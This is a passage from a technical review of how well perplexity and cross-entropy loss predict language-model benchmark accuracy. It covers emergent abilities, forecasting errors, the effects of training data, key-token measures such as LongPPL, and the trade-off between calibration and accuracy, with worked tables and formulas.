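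If the logarithm of the score is linear in the loss, each equal reduction in loss multiplies the score by the same factor. A reduction that takes a weak model from 5 points to 6 would take a stronger one from 50 to 60. Xuyang and colleagues think Huang and colleagues saw a short stretch of this curve that looked straight. The S-shaped curve can fit both results, because it bends upward at the bottom and is nearly straight in the middle.

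An accelerating curve also looks like a sudden jump when a researcher plots only a few models of very different sizes. In 2022 researchers described tasks on which models below a certain size score close to chance and larger models score well above it, and called these abilities emergent. Researchers have disputed ever since whether the jumps are real.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, only one wording counts as correct, and the model draws its answer at random from its own probabilities. The chance that it writes the correct answer is 2 to the power of minus the answer's total surprisal. At a task loss of 1 bit per token, the chance is 0.1%, and lowering the loss by 0.05 bits per token raises the chance to 0.14%. At 0.15 bits per token, the chance is 35%, and the same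 reduction raises it to 50%. As the loss falls steadily, the accuracy stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. The rise is sharper for longer answers. Programs are long answers that one mistake can break, which may be why the logarithmic curve fits code well.

If this account is right, a smoother score should reveal steady progress before the jump, and it often does. In Qin and colleagues' experiment, bits per byte on school mathematics and programming kept falling with general loss, even in models that could solve almost none of the problems. OpenAI used the same regularity for GPT-4. According to Krajewski and colleagues, it forecast the model's result on a programming test by extrapolating the average logarithm of the pass rate from models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute. The average followed the trend, though individual problems sometimes went against it.

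Du and colleagues disagreed in 2024, arguing that the jumps are real breaks that depend on the pretraining loss. They hold that a model stays at chance on a task until its loss falls below a threshold specific to that task, then improves, whether or not the score is smooth. Later work leaves both explanations possible. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) report in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* that changing the score removes some of the jumps, while other researchers have found tasks that stay "stubbornly emergent" under every score they tried.

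The two accounts agree that a small reduction in loss, measured in bits, gives no extra accuracy to a model well below the steep part of the curve. They disagree about whether the model's loss on the task would show that the steep part was near. Neither account gives a way to calculate where the steep part begins, so the loss on general text can't show whether a model is close to it on a benchmark that nobody has tried.

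### Forecasts that miss

Fitting a curve to models already tested is easier than predicting the score of a model not yet trained. Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens of text. Within these experiments, task loss and similar measures explained more than 95% of the variance in accuracy on most benchmarks. The researchers then fitted curves to only the lower-compute runs and predicted accuracy for runs with up to 6.7 times more compute.

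They tried two routes. The first predicted the task loss from compute and then the accuracy from the task loss, using either a straight line or the logistic curve. The second skipped the loss and fitted accuracy to compute directly:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Here $C$ is the training compute, $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted for each benchmark, and $Q$ is the accuracy, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. Over 12 benchmarks, predicting accuracy through loss gave an average error of 4.4 points with the straight line and 4.7 with the logistic curve, while predicting it directly gave 1.5. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to compounding, since an error in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted accuracy and a steep curve magnifies it. On the invented curve above, an error of 0.01 bits per byte in the loss at the midpoint shifts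 the predicted accuracy by about 1.75 points.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer forecast from a single training run of the open model OLMo 3 7B. Using versions of the model saved during the first 80,000 training steps, they fitted a curve from loss on general web text to accuracy, then predicted accuracy after 1.4 million steps. On HellaSwag the forecast from loss was wrong by 9.4 points, even though the curve had explained more than 90% of the variance in the early versions.

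The researchers compared this with a proxy tied to the task. The model reads a solution written by an expert, usually a stronger model, and for each token they record statistics such as whether the expert's token is among the model's five most probable. For each benchmark, they chose the one of 80 such statistics that extrapolated best within the early part of the run. On HellaSwag, the chosen statistic's forecast was off by 0.3 points.

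HellaSwag is one of the more extreme cases. The table gives the errors for several of the ten benchmarks, in points.

| Benchmark | Forecast from general loss | Forecast from compute | Forecast from task proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 9.4 | 10.5 | 0.3 |
| ARC Challenge | 13.1 | 7.1 | 2.2 |
| MMLU | 3.6 | 5.8 | 0.1 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 2.5 | 6.8 | 2.9 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 1.1 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
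| ARC Easy | 0.1 | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| Average over all ten | 5.9 | 5.5 | 2.4 |

The general loss predicted scores better than the proxy on three of the ten benchmarks, and its prediction for ARC Easy was almost exact. Each error comes from one prediction for one model, so errors as small as 0.1 points are probably partly luck. The average error is more reliable, and the proxy's is less than half that of the general loss.

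Lourie and colleagues asked how often such forecasts have a chance of working. They re-examined 46 benchmarks from a study by Gadre and colleagues, which had reported that accuracy follows a simple function of the loss on general text. Accuracy improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of the 46 (39%). As the loss fell, accuracy on the other 28, which include well-known tests, got worse, rose and then fell, jumped, or showed no trend that they could separate from noise. An average over many benchmarks is usually much smoother, which is why studies that report averages, like those of Huang and Qin, find a tighter relation than studies that look at benchmarks one at a time.

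### Why training data matters

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing models that trained on different text. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, both open text collections, and plotted their accuracy against their loss on different held-out texts. On HellaSwag, the two groups followed the same curve when the held-out text was C4. When it was a collection of code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models seemed far better, because they reached the same accuracy at a higher loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the RedPajama models looked better when the held-out text was C4 and worse when it was code.

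The likely reason is that C4 consists of ordinary web pages with little code. A model trained on it predicts code badly, which raises its loss but doesn't lower its accuracy on questions in English. On the plot, its accuracy therefore looks high for its loss.

Training loss can mislead when comparing collections of training text, since easier text yields a lower loss whether or not it teaches the model anything useful. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) therefore compares collections by predicting the bits per byte of each benchmark's own answers and converting those to accuracy. The paper selects training documents by their similarity to a benchmark's questions. With seven billion parameters and 140 billion tokens of text, models trained on documents selected for MMLU scored 53.0 on MMLU and 59.2 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a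 passage. Models trained on documents selected for LAMBADA scored 26.2 on MMLU and 75.5 on LAMBADA. Selecting documents for all ten of the paper's main benchmarks together worked as well as training 4.7 times longer on unselected text.

Loss is a much better guide to a model's abilities when the training data stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) calls this the perplexity-capability correspondence. It rests on a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, which found that models trained on the same data that reach the same loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size, architecture, settings or tokenizer. *Small-Scale Experiments* assumes the correspondence in its experiments and limits it to research that changes the model but not the data. The correspondence fits what Qin and colleagues found, and their paraphrases suggest that it still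 holds after some rewriting of the data.

A lower pretraining loss does not always lead to better benchmark scores. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied weight decay, a training setting that keeps a model's parameters small, and then trained each model further to solve reasoning problems step by step. In three of five groups, some models with similar pretraining loss ended up with different accuracy. In three groups, some models with a lower loss had lower accuracy, and the weight decay that gave the lowest loss was not always the best choice. Loss may predict what a model can do right after pretraining better than it predicts how well the model learns from further training.

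### General loss and task loss

Task loss removes one of the two steps between perplexity and accuracy, so it should predict scores better than general loss. It usually does, but not always. Patel and colleagues ranked 18 models on six demanding tests in mathematics, science and programming. The models came from six families, had 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, and had been trained further to reason through hard problems. Loss on ten million tokens of web text had an average rank correlation of only 0.36 with accuracy. Loss on worked solutions to the test problems, with more weight on tokens that an expert model found probable, did no better, at 0.33.

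A ranking that combined many token statistics reached 0.81. It had an advantage over loss, because Patel and colleagues had fitted it to the models' scores on four of the six tests before trying it on the other two. The best single statistic, chosen in the same way, reached 0.54. Huang and colleagues had compared only base models, reasoning that further training makes a model a poor predictor of arbitrary text.

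In chemistry, the gap between predicting text and doing a task can be wider still. For *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) trained models on molecules written as strings of symbols. The models learned to fill in hidden symbols rather than predict the next one, but their loss is also a cross-entropy. It fell steadily with more parameters, data and training. The researchers then tested the models on 36 tasks that involved predicting molecular properties, such as whether a compound acts against HIV.

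Larger models mostly did better on these tasks, but longer training often did not help. Sagawa and Kojima froze one model at 17 points during training and fitted a simple linear predictor to its internal representation each time. On 26 of the 36 tasks, the results tended to get worse as the loss improved. Accuracy peaked before the model had finished its first pass through the data. When they instead fine-tuned the whole model for each task, the results leveled off early.

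The model's loss on the molecules in the test sets fell too, so a mismatch between training and test text can't be the main cause. A more likely cause is that a molecule's string does not contain the property, so learning which compounds act against a virus would not help a model predict the strings. In language benchmarks, by contrast, the answer to a question is itself text, and sentences like it occur in the training data, so a model that gets better at predicting text also gets better at predicting answers.

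### The range of models compared

As in the speech-recognition tests, the correlation depends on how much the compared models differ. Lourie and colleagues found no relation between loss and accuracy on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, in one set of models with up to a billion parameters. They did see a trend in another set, which covered a wider range of loss.

The same effect appears in Huang and colleagues' results. Across all 19 models in the knowledge comparison, the correlation between bits per character and score was −0.935. Among the six largest, five with at least 52 billion parameters and Mixtral with a comparable total, it was only −0.31. These six differ by 0.041 bits per character, for which the fitted line predicts a spread of 5.7 points, but their scores lie within 2.2 points of each other. Mixtral has the second-highest loss of the six and the highest score. Developers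 choosing between two models are usually comparing candidates of similar quality, so a correlation measured from the weakest model to the strongest overstates how useful the loss is for that choice.

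## Which words the bits fall on

One model can beat another by 0.01 bits per token by being slightly better at every token or much better at one token in a thousand. A gain of 0.01 bits on every token raises the probability of each correct token by 0.7%, for example from 50% to 50.35%, which would rarely change what the model writes. A gain of 10 bits on a single token raises its probability by a factor of 1,024, for example from 1 in 2,048 to 1 in 2. If that token is the dose in a medical report, the better model writes the correct dose half the time and the other almost never does.

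### How uneven surprisal is

Most of the bits in a text usually come from a minority of its tokens. After "the United States of", a good model gives "America" a probability close to 1, so the word takes almost no bits, while a surname that hasn't appeared before can easily take 10. The table uses invented figures for a text that averages about 2 bits per token.

| Kind of token | Share of tokens | Surprisal, bits | Bits added to the average | Share of all bits |
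|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly certain | 60% | 0.1 | 0.06 | 3% |
| Moderately predictable | 25% | 2 | 0.50 | 24% |
| Hard | 15% | 10 | 1.50 | 73% |

Halving the surprisal of every nearly certain token in this text would save 0.03 bits per token, the same as lowering the surprisal of the hard tokens by 2%. *Not All Tokens Are What You Need In Thinking* (2025) cites earlier work which found that deleting low-surprisal tokens from a passage has little effect on how well a model understands the rest.

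Dudy and Bedrick (2020) argue in *Are Some Words Worth More than Others?* that a model can score well on average while predicting rare words poorly, because common words fill most positions in a text. They tested four widely used models on Wikipedia articles and found that some correctly predicted surprisingly few of the rare words even once. They propose scoring common, moderately common and rare words separately. They also point out that perplexity treats every piece of a long word alike. A tokenizer might cut "velociraptor" into three pieces, and the later pieces are much easier to predict once the model has seen the first.

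### Tokens that depend on distant text

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in long documents. A model can predict most tokens in a report from the paragraphs just before them, but a few, such as a figure that last appeared 20 pages earlier, depend on distant text. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* concluded that perplexity may reflect only how well a model uses nearby text.

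In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used LongEval, a test in which a model must find one line in a long prompt and report what it contains. They measured perplexity separately on the tokens of the answer and on the other tokens of the response. The table converts their results for CLEX-7B, a model with a 64,000-token context, to bits.

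| Prompt length, tokens | Accuracy | Answer tokens, bits per token | Other tokens, bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 82% | 0.39 | 1.15 |
| 3,000 | 34% | 1.22 | 1.21 |
| 4,000 | 84% | 0.30 | 1.12 |
| 13,000 | 56% | 0.62 | 1.10 |
| 21,000 | 24% | 1.16 | 1.12 |
| 28,000 | 24% | 1.37 | 1.16 |

Between 4,000 and 28,000 tokens, accuracy fell by 60 points. The surprisal of the answer tokens rose by 1.07 bits per token, but that of the other tokens rose by only 0.05. Answer-token surprisal also tracked the odd drop in accuracy at 3,000 tokens. The average surprisal over a long text with few answer tokens would barely change in either case.

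Ordinary text has no marked answers, so Fang and colleagues devised a way to find the tokens that matter. They call the resulting measure LongPPL, and it works as follows:

1. Choose an evaluator, a model that handles long documents well. Their main choice was Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct.
2. Compute the evaluator's surprisal for each token of a long document twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only about the last 4,096 tokens.
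3. Keep the tokens whose surprisal is more than 2 nats (2.89 bits) lower with the full text. The distant text makes these tokens at least 7.4 times more probable.
4. Discard any of them that still have a surprisal of 2 nats or more with the full text, because they are hard to predict in any context. The tokens that remain are the key tokens.
5. Give the model under test the full document, average its surprisal over the key tokens alone, and convert the average to perplexity.

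On LongEval, the drop in surprisal alone separated answer tokens from the others with 85.6% accuracy. Adding the filter in step 4 raised the accuracy to 98.2%.

Fang and colleagues then scored nine models on 50 government reports of up to 32,000 tokens and compared the scores with the models' results on three long-document benchmarks. A correlation near −1 means that models with lower perplexity do better on the benchmarks.

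| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.18 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Perplexity on phrases that recur in the document | −0.44 | −0.11 | −0.05 |
| LongPPL, Qwen2-72B as evaluator | −0.96 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| LongPPL, Llama 3.1 8B as evaluator | −0.96 | −0.89 | −0.90 |

The measures disagree, for example, on two of the nine models: Mistral 7B with a 32,000-token context, and a version of it extended to 128,000 tokens with a method called YaRN. The YaRN version averages 0.04 fewer bits per token over all tokens, but the original averages 0.45 fewer on the key tokens.

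The comparison probably exaggerates the weakness of ordinary perplexity, because the nine models use several tokenizers and their raw perplexities aren't directly comparable. With only nine models, a correlation of −0.90 is also compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to −0.98. The benchmarks have limits too. According to *100-LongBench* (2025), LongBench gave similar scores to two methods of extending a model's context that the paper's own test distinguished.

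A training experiment also gives evidence that these tokens matter. Fang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B further on long books, giving more weight to tokens that distant text made more probable. After 200 steps, the model scored 46% on LongEval and 49.7 on RULER, compared with 24% and 42.7 after ordinary training. Its average on six tests with short prompts was the same as with ordinary training. When they trained on scientific papers instead, the gain on LongEval was only 2 points.

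Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, used LongPPL on 10,000 government reports, with Llama 3.1 8B as the evaluator. Key tokens made up only 1.42% of the 327.5 million tokens. The evaluator predicted another 25.2% well, but the distant text slightly raised their surprisal. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on up to 100 billion tokens of mostly long text. LongPPL fell throughout, while scores on RULER rose with no clear sign of leveling off. Almost any measure of a model improves with more training, so this result is weaker evidence for LongPPL than its ranking of different models.

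### What each stretch of context adds

Distant text lowers the average loss very little. In *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested three models on six Project Gutenberg books and varied how much preceding text the models could use. The paper labels its results perplexity, but its formula gives an average loss, presumably in nats. The table converts the savings to bits per token.

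| Increase in context, tokens | Yi-6B | YaRN-7B | LongLoRA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 0.039 | 0.038 | 0.048 |
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.042 |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.030 |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.023 |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 0.013 | 0.012 | 0.013 |

The last row shows the benefit of 32,000 extra tokens of context, the length of a short novel. This benefit is about as large as the gap between two training runs of the same small model that differ only in their random seeds.

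Cagnetta and colleagues explain why the gains shrink. A model can learn to use a token $n$ positions back only if its training text is long enough for correlations at that distance to stand out from chance. Those correlations fade as $n^{-\beta}$, and the chance fluctuations shrink with the square root of the number of training tokens, $P$. The greatest usable distance $n^*$ and the reducible loss $L - H_\infty$ then follow

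$$n^* \propto P^{1/(2\beta)} \qquad\qquad L - H_\infty \propto (n^*)^{-\gamma} = P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

where $\gamma$ is the rate at which the next token becomes more predictable with longer context. They measured $\beta$ at 0.88 for simple stories and 0.94 for Wikipedia articles, so doubling the usable distance takes about 3.4 and 3.7 times as much training text.

In Hu's books, each doubling of context saved on average 72% to 76% as many bits as the previous doubling. The measured values of $\gamma$ imply higher figures, 80% for the stories and 83% for the articles. The theory has been tested only over much shorter contexts, because the models of Cagnetta and colleagues could use just a few tens of tokens.

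Hu and colleagues found that with each doubling of context, 40 to 55% of tokens became easier to predict and 35 to 46% became harder, so the small average gain was the net result of many changes in both directions. Nouns and adjectives gained the most, and the first token of a word usually gained more than the later ones. Tokens also gained when the added text repeated the phrase they belonged to. The models' predictions became more confident with longer context even when they were wrong, which Hu and colleagues suggest may explain part of the fall in loss.

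Hu and colleagues conclude that a large share of tokens benefits from distant text, while Fang and colleagues conclude that very few do. Both can be right, because Hu and colleagues counted every change and LongPPL keeps only large ones. Key tokens make up 1.42% of tokens and each saves at least 2.89 bits, which averages to at least 0.041 bits per token over the whole text. Hu's models saved 0.07 to 0.10 bits per token when the context grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The texts and models differ, but the comparison suggests that one or two tokens in a hundred could account for about half of the net saving.

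### Deciding words in paired sentences

The uneven spread of bits also affects tests of grammar. BLiMP, for example, pairs "Katherine can't help herself" with "Katherine can't help himself". A model that has learned the rule should assign the incorrect sentence a lower probability, and the difference should come from the words "herself" and "himself".

*Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* tests whether a difference in perplexity comes from the words that decide which label is correct, using four base models with three to seven billion parameters. Each prompt contains a pair of sentences, each with a label such as "ambiguous" or "unambiguous". One version of the prompt labels the sentences correctly, and the other swaps the sentences so that the labels are wrong. A model passes if it gives the correct version a lower perplexity. The paper then calculates how much of the difference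 comes from those deciding words.

One check used lists of nonsense words in which a single real word made the difference. Nearly all of the difference in bits fell on that word, as expected. On the two BLiMP tasks, the deciding words explained at most about half of the difference. They explained more on pairs of ambiguous and unambiguous sentences, and sometimes all of it. On sentences containing stereotypes, the deciding words explained up to half, and the final period also contributed. Accuracy did not rise and fall with these shares, so a model could pass most pairs in a task while much of the difference came from other words.

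Some of the remaining difference may be legitimate, since an unexpected word also changes what is likely to follow it. The measure also distorts the shares, because it compares single-token perplexities instead of surprisals. A token whose surprisal rises from 10 to 11 bits adds 1,024 to the difference, while a rise from 1 to 3 bits adds only 6. So one rare word can outweigh several tokens that together account for more of the bits.

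### Searching for where two models differ

LongPPL and the paired sentences require a researcher to decide in advance which tokens matter. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BehaviorBox*, instead search for the kinds of text on which two models differ. They used about 80 million words from web pages, code, scientific papers, books and Wikipedia. For each word, they combined a numerical description of the word in its context with the probabilities the two models gave it.

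They then trained a sparse autoencoder, the tool Gao and colleagues used on GPT-4, to describe each word with a few of 3,000 features. For each feature, they collected up to 50 of the words that activated it most strongly. They kept a feature only if the models' probabilities for its words typically differed by more than 0.1 or by a factor of more than 2.72 (1.44 bits). Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet described each group of words, and the researchers corrected or discarded bad descriptions.

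Meta's Llama 2 7B and the open model OLMo 2 7B had perplexities of 9.856 and 9.803 per word, a gap of only 0.008 bits per word. BehaviorBox still found differences between models this close, such as in how well they predicted formatting and particular sentence structures. The 13-billion-parameter versions were better than the smaller ones by 0.16 to 0.17 bits per word, partly because they better predicted archaic spelling and dialect. Models tuned for chat predicted text worse on average but did better on some kinds of dialogue.

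These groups are best treated as hypotheses. The two models' probabilities make up 70% of the size of the autoencoder's input, so the search favors words on which the models differ. With 3,000 features, some groups will also look meaningful by chance. Scoring both models on new text that fits a group's description would test that description. The method also doesn't show how many bits each group contributes to the overall gap.

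### The mix of text in the test

The average depends on the mix of text in the test as well as on the models. Suppose a new model uses 0.10 fewer bits per byte than an old one on code and 0.02 more on prose. If 30% of the test's bytes are code, the new model leads by 0.016 bits per byte. If only 10% are code, it trails by 0.008. They tie when one sixth of the bytes are code. The test with more code would mislead a team that wanted a better model for writing prose.

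Evaluators may not notice what mix of text they have chosen. If a test contains 1,000 web pages of 500 words and 1,000 books of 70,000 words, the web pages supply only 0.7% of the words. A model could get worse on web pages by half a bit per word and raise the average by less than 0.004 bits per word. Averaging per token instead of per byte changes the mix again, because tokenizers cut code and prose into pieces of different average length.

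Llama 3 70B's lead over Llama 2 70B is about 0.46 bits per token on Wikipedia text and 0.02 on web pages. On a test with equal numbers of tokens from each, the lead would be about 0.24, which doesn't match the lead on either kind of text. If evaluators need a single number instead of a separate lead for each kind, they should weight each kind by its share of the text that people will use the model for.

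### What choosing tokens costs

Scoring selected tokens can rank models more usefully than averaging over all tokens. *On the Fallacy of Global Token Perplexity in Spoken Language Model Evaluation* (2026) replaced the overall average with other measures for models that generate speech. The new measures matched listeners' ratings more closely and changed how the models compared.

But a researcher's choice of tokens can determine the result, even unintentionally. LongPPL depends on the evaluator, the two thresholds, the length of the short context and the documents. Without the filter in step 4, its correlation with the benchmarks almost disappeared. When Fang and colleagues used each model as its own evaluator, eight of the nine models scored between 1.64 and 1.75, because the filter keeps only tokens that the evaluator already predicts well.

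The choice of evaluator can also reverse a comparison. With Qwen2-72B as the evaluator, Mistral 7B had a LongPPL of 2.68 and Qwen2-7B had 2.96, so Mistral 7B led by 0.14 bits per key token. With Mistral Large 2 as the evaluator, Mistral 7B had 3.35 and Qwen2-7B had 2.73, so Qwen2-7B led by 0.30 bits. A developer who tried both evaluators and reported only one could make either model look better.

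The selected tokens can also be wrong for the task. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) used several measures to compare styles of step-by-step reasoning. Ordinary token perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.82, and two versions of LongPPL had 0.60 and 0.62. The reasoning texts fit within LongPPL's short context, so it had no distant text to detect.

Scoring fewer tokens also makes the result noisier. If tokens were independent and the spread stayed the same, averaging over 1.42% of them would make the standard error about eight times larger. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) excluded documents with fewer than 10 key tokens because their scores were often unstable, with occasional extreme spikes. Qiao and colleagues pooled the key tokens from all documents before averaging, which prevents the spikes but gives some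 documents far more weight than others, because documents had between 6 and 7,127 key tokens each. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) had 3,920 key tokens in 49 documents, about 80 per document, compared with an average of 466 in Qiao's reports.

The best protection is to fix the selection rule before scoring any model and to report the ordinary average beside the average over the selected tokens. Qiao and colleagues kept Fang's thresholds and context length, fixed the key tokens in advance and used the same ones for every model they trained, so their results test the rule on models that were not used to design it.

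## Confidence and accuracy

A model gets a low perplexity by giving high probabilities to the right tokens, which requires avoiding near-certainty on wrong ones. Its accuracy is the share of positions at which its most probable token is the right one, regardless of how probable that token is. A model can therefore become more accurate and still get a worse perplexity if it also becomes too confident.

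### A two-choice example

Suppose every question in a test has two possible answers, and a model always gives its preferred answer the same probability, $c$. If the preferred answer is right in a share $a$ of the questions, the cross-entropy in bits per answer is

$$L = -a\log_2 c - (1-a)\log_2(1-c)$$

| Share of answers right | Probability of the preferred answer | Surprisal when right | Surprisal when wrong | Cross-entropy, bits per answer |
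|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0.32 | 2.32 | 0.72 |
| 85% | 99% | 0.01 | 6.64 | 1.01 |
| 85% | 85% | 0.23 | 2.74 | 0.61 |

The model that is right 85% of the time at 99% confidence has a cross-entropy 0.29 bits per answer higher than the less accurate model's. Its cross-entropy is even higher than the 1 bit of a model that guesses, giving each answer a probability of 50%. Lowering its confidence to 85% changes none of its answers but reduces its cross-entropy to 0.61 bits, which is below the less accurate model's.

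A model is calibrated if the answers to which it gives a probability of 85% are right 85% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The penalty for poor calibration grows much faster than the mismatch. For a model that is right 85% of the time, the penalty is 0.0006 bits per answer for one percentage point of overconfidence, 0.10 bits for ten points and 0.40 bits for fourteen.

A well-calibrated model can still predict poorly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that a model is perfectly calibrated if it ignores the context and always predicts each token's overall frequency.

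### How much accuracy extra confidence requires

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, worked out how much more accurate a model has to become to make up for a rise in confidence. They set the old and new cross-entropies equal and solved for the new accuracy. If the old model's cross-entropy is $L$ and the new model's confidence is $c'$, the critical accuracy is

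$$a' = \frac{L + \log_2(1-c')}{\log_2(1-c') - \log_2 c'}$$

If the new model's accuracy is below $a'$, its perplexity is higher than the old model's. The table shows the formula's results for three starting models.

| New confidence | Start: 50% right, 60% confident | Start: 80% right, 80% confident | Start: 90% right, 60% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64.6% | 80.0% | 76.3% |
| 90% | 72.3% | 82.0% | 79.7% |
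| 95% | 77.5% | 84.7% | 83.0% |
| 99% | 84.7% | 89.3% | 88.2% |
| 99.9% | 89.7% | 92.8% | 92.0% |

At 99% confidence, a model needs an accuracy of 89.3% to match the perplexity of the model that is right 80% of the time at 80% confidence, which is why 85% was not enough. The required accuracy approaches 100% as confidence does, because a single mistake made with complete certainty has infinite surprisal.

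The last column shows the opposite error. A model that is right 90% of the time but 60% confident has a cross-entropy of 0.80 bits per answer. A model that is right 80% of the time and 90% confident has a lower cross-entropy, 0.79, even though it makes twice as many mistakes. Veličković and colleagues call such cases an "unjustified free lunch".

The formula assumes two possible answers and the same confidence every time. Real models' confidence varies from token to token, and often no single confidence value would reproduce both their loss and their accuracy. The curves therefore show that the less accurate model can have the lower perplexity, but not how often this happens.

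### Short and long strings

To compare loss with accuracy, Veličković and colleagues trained a small transformer on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Transformers that learn this task on short strings usually fail on longer ones. The training strings had up to 16 digits. The researchers saved the model every 100 steps during 5,000 steps of training, then measured each saved version's loss and accuracy on new strings.

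On new strings of familiar lengths, the correlation between loss and accuracy was −0.94, and versions with lower loss were nearly always more accurate. On strings of 128 digits, the correlation was positive. The most accurate version on these long strings had one of the highest losses and was among the most confident. The model's confidence was justified on short strings, but it raised the loss on long ones, where the model made more mistakes.

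All the points come from one training run of one small model, on a task that researchers chose because transformers generalise badly on it. The result is good evidence that the relation can reverse on unfamiliar material, but it does not show how often this happens with ordinary text.

### A copying error that the average hides

The same paper proves that a model can have a low average loss and still give a wrong output. In its copying task, a model reads a string of zeros and ones followed by a stop symbol, and must then reproduce the string exactly.

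The proof uses a theorem from *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025). The theorem applies to two prompts of equal length that end in the same token. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$, there is a fraction $\delta$ such that, if the prompts differ in at most that fraction of their tokens, each next-token probability differs between them by at most $\varepsilon$. Changing one token before the last therefore barely changes the prediction if the prompt is long enough.

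The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose the model correctly copies a string, however far the string is extended, and always gives the right digit a probability above 1/2 by some fixed margin.
2. Take a stretch longer than $1/\delta$ digits and flip one digit. The two prompts now differ in less than a fraction $\delta$ of their tokens.
3. By the theorem, the model's probabilities for the altered string are almost the same as for the original. The original digits remain the most probable at every step, so the model writes out the original string.
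4. That output is wrong at the flipped digit. The surprisal there is high, but the average divides it by the length of the string, and at all the other digits the surprisal is almost the same as before.

If the model never gives any digit a probability below one in a million, the flipped digit adds at most 19.9 bits of loss. That is 0.02 bits per digit in a string of 1,000 digits and 0.0002 in a string of 100,000. If the model copies the original string with near-certainty, its average loss on the string with the flipped digit approaches zero as the string grows. The training signal from the mistake shrinks in the same way, so training does little to correct it.

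The proof assumes a transformer that reads only preceding tokens and represents each token's position with numbers that stay within a fixed range, as most current designs do. It also assumes that probabilities have a lower limit, as they do in practice. The model must always choose its most probable digit, although a similar result holds for random sampling if errors on the original string are rare. The theorem does not give the size of $\delta$, so it doesn't show how long a string must be before the failure appears.

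The proof is also a weaker argument against perplexity than it first seems. A copy with one wrong digit in 1,000 is 99.9% right, and counts as a failure only because the task demands a perfect copy. The total surprisal reveals the error, since a total of 19.9 bits means the model gives the correct copy a probability of about one in a million. The error is hidden only when the total is divided by the length. LongPPL, which averages over a few selected tokens, would dilute the error much less.

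Veličković and colleagues tested the prediction on a small transformer trained to copy up to 16 digits and on Google's Gemma 3 4B, which they prompted to copy. They compared a string of zeros with the same string ending in a 1. As the strings got longer, the probability of copying the zeros mostly stayed high, the probability of copying the final 1 fell sharply, and the two average losses converged.

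The Gemma results were noisy because Gemma can write many tokens besides 0 and 1, and it sometimes predicted a line break or the end of its turn too early. The researchers therefore drew trend lines through the points. The test also used only one kind of string. Copying a long run of zeros requires counting them, which language models do badly, so Gemma might have missed the final 1 just because it miscounted. The results fit the theory, but they don't show that the same thing happens in ordinary documents.

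Pasten and colleagues tested the theorem on several language models with a prompt of 190 zeros. In 100 attempts, changing one randomly chosen zero to a 1 never changed any model's prediction of the next digit. This shows that the models are insensitive to small changes, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, since 0 is a sensible guess after 189 zeros and a single 1. Transformers weigh earlier tokens using a mechanism called attention. Changing how attention scales with prompt length made the models noticeably more sensitive, so this insensitivity depends partly on design.

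### Recalibrating before the comparison

The usual reply to the overconfidence problem is to correct each model's confidence first and compare the losses afterwards. The simplest correction has one adjustable number, the temperature $T$:

$$p_T(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/T}}{\sum_z p(z)^{1/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 spreads probability more evenly over the tokens, and a temperature below 1 concentrates it. In the two-choice example, a temperature of 2.65 turns a confidence of 99% into 85%. The ranking of the tokens by probability never changes, so the most probable token and the accuracy stay the same. Zeineldeen and colleagues adjusted the temperature in their speech-recognition tests, which changed perplexity but barely affected word errors.

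An evaluator finds the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy on one set of held-out text, then scores the model on another. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) notes that fitting a single number is unlikely to overfit the sample. The exception is a sample so small that the model gets everything right. The best temperature is then zero, which makes the model completely certain and more overconfident.

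Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, explain what the correction removes. Let $C$ be the true frequencies of the outcomes in all the cases where a model makes a particular prediction $q$. The average loss is then

$$L = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(C \,\|\, q)\right]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[H(C)\right]}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

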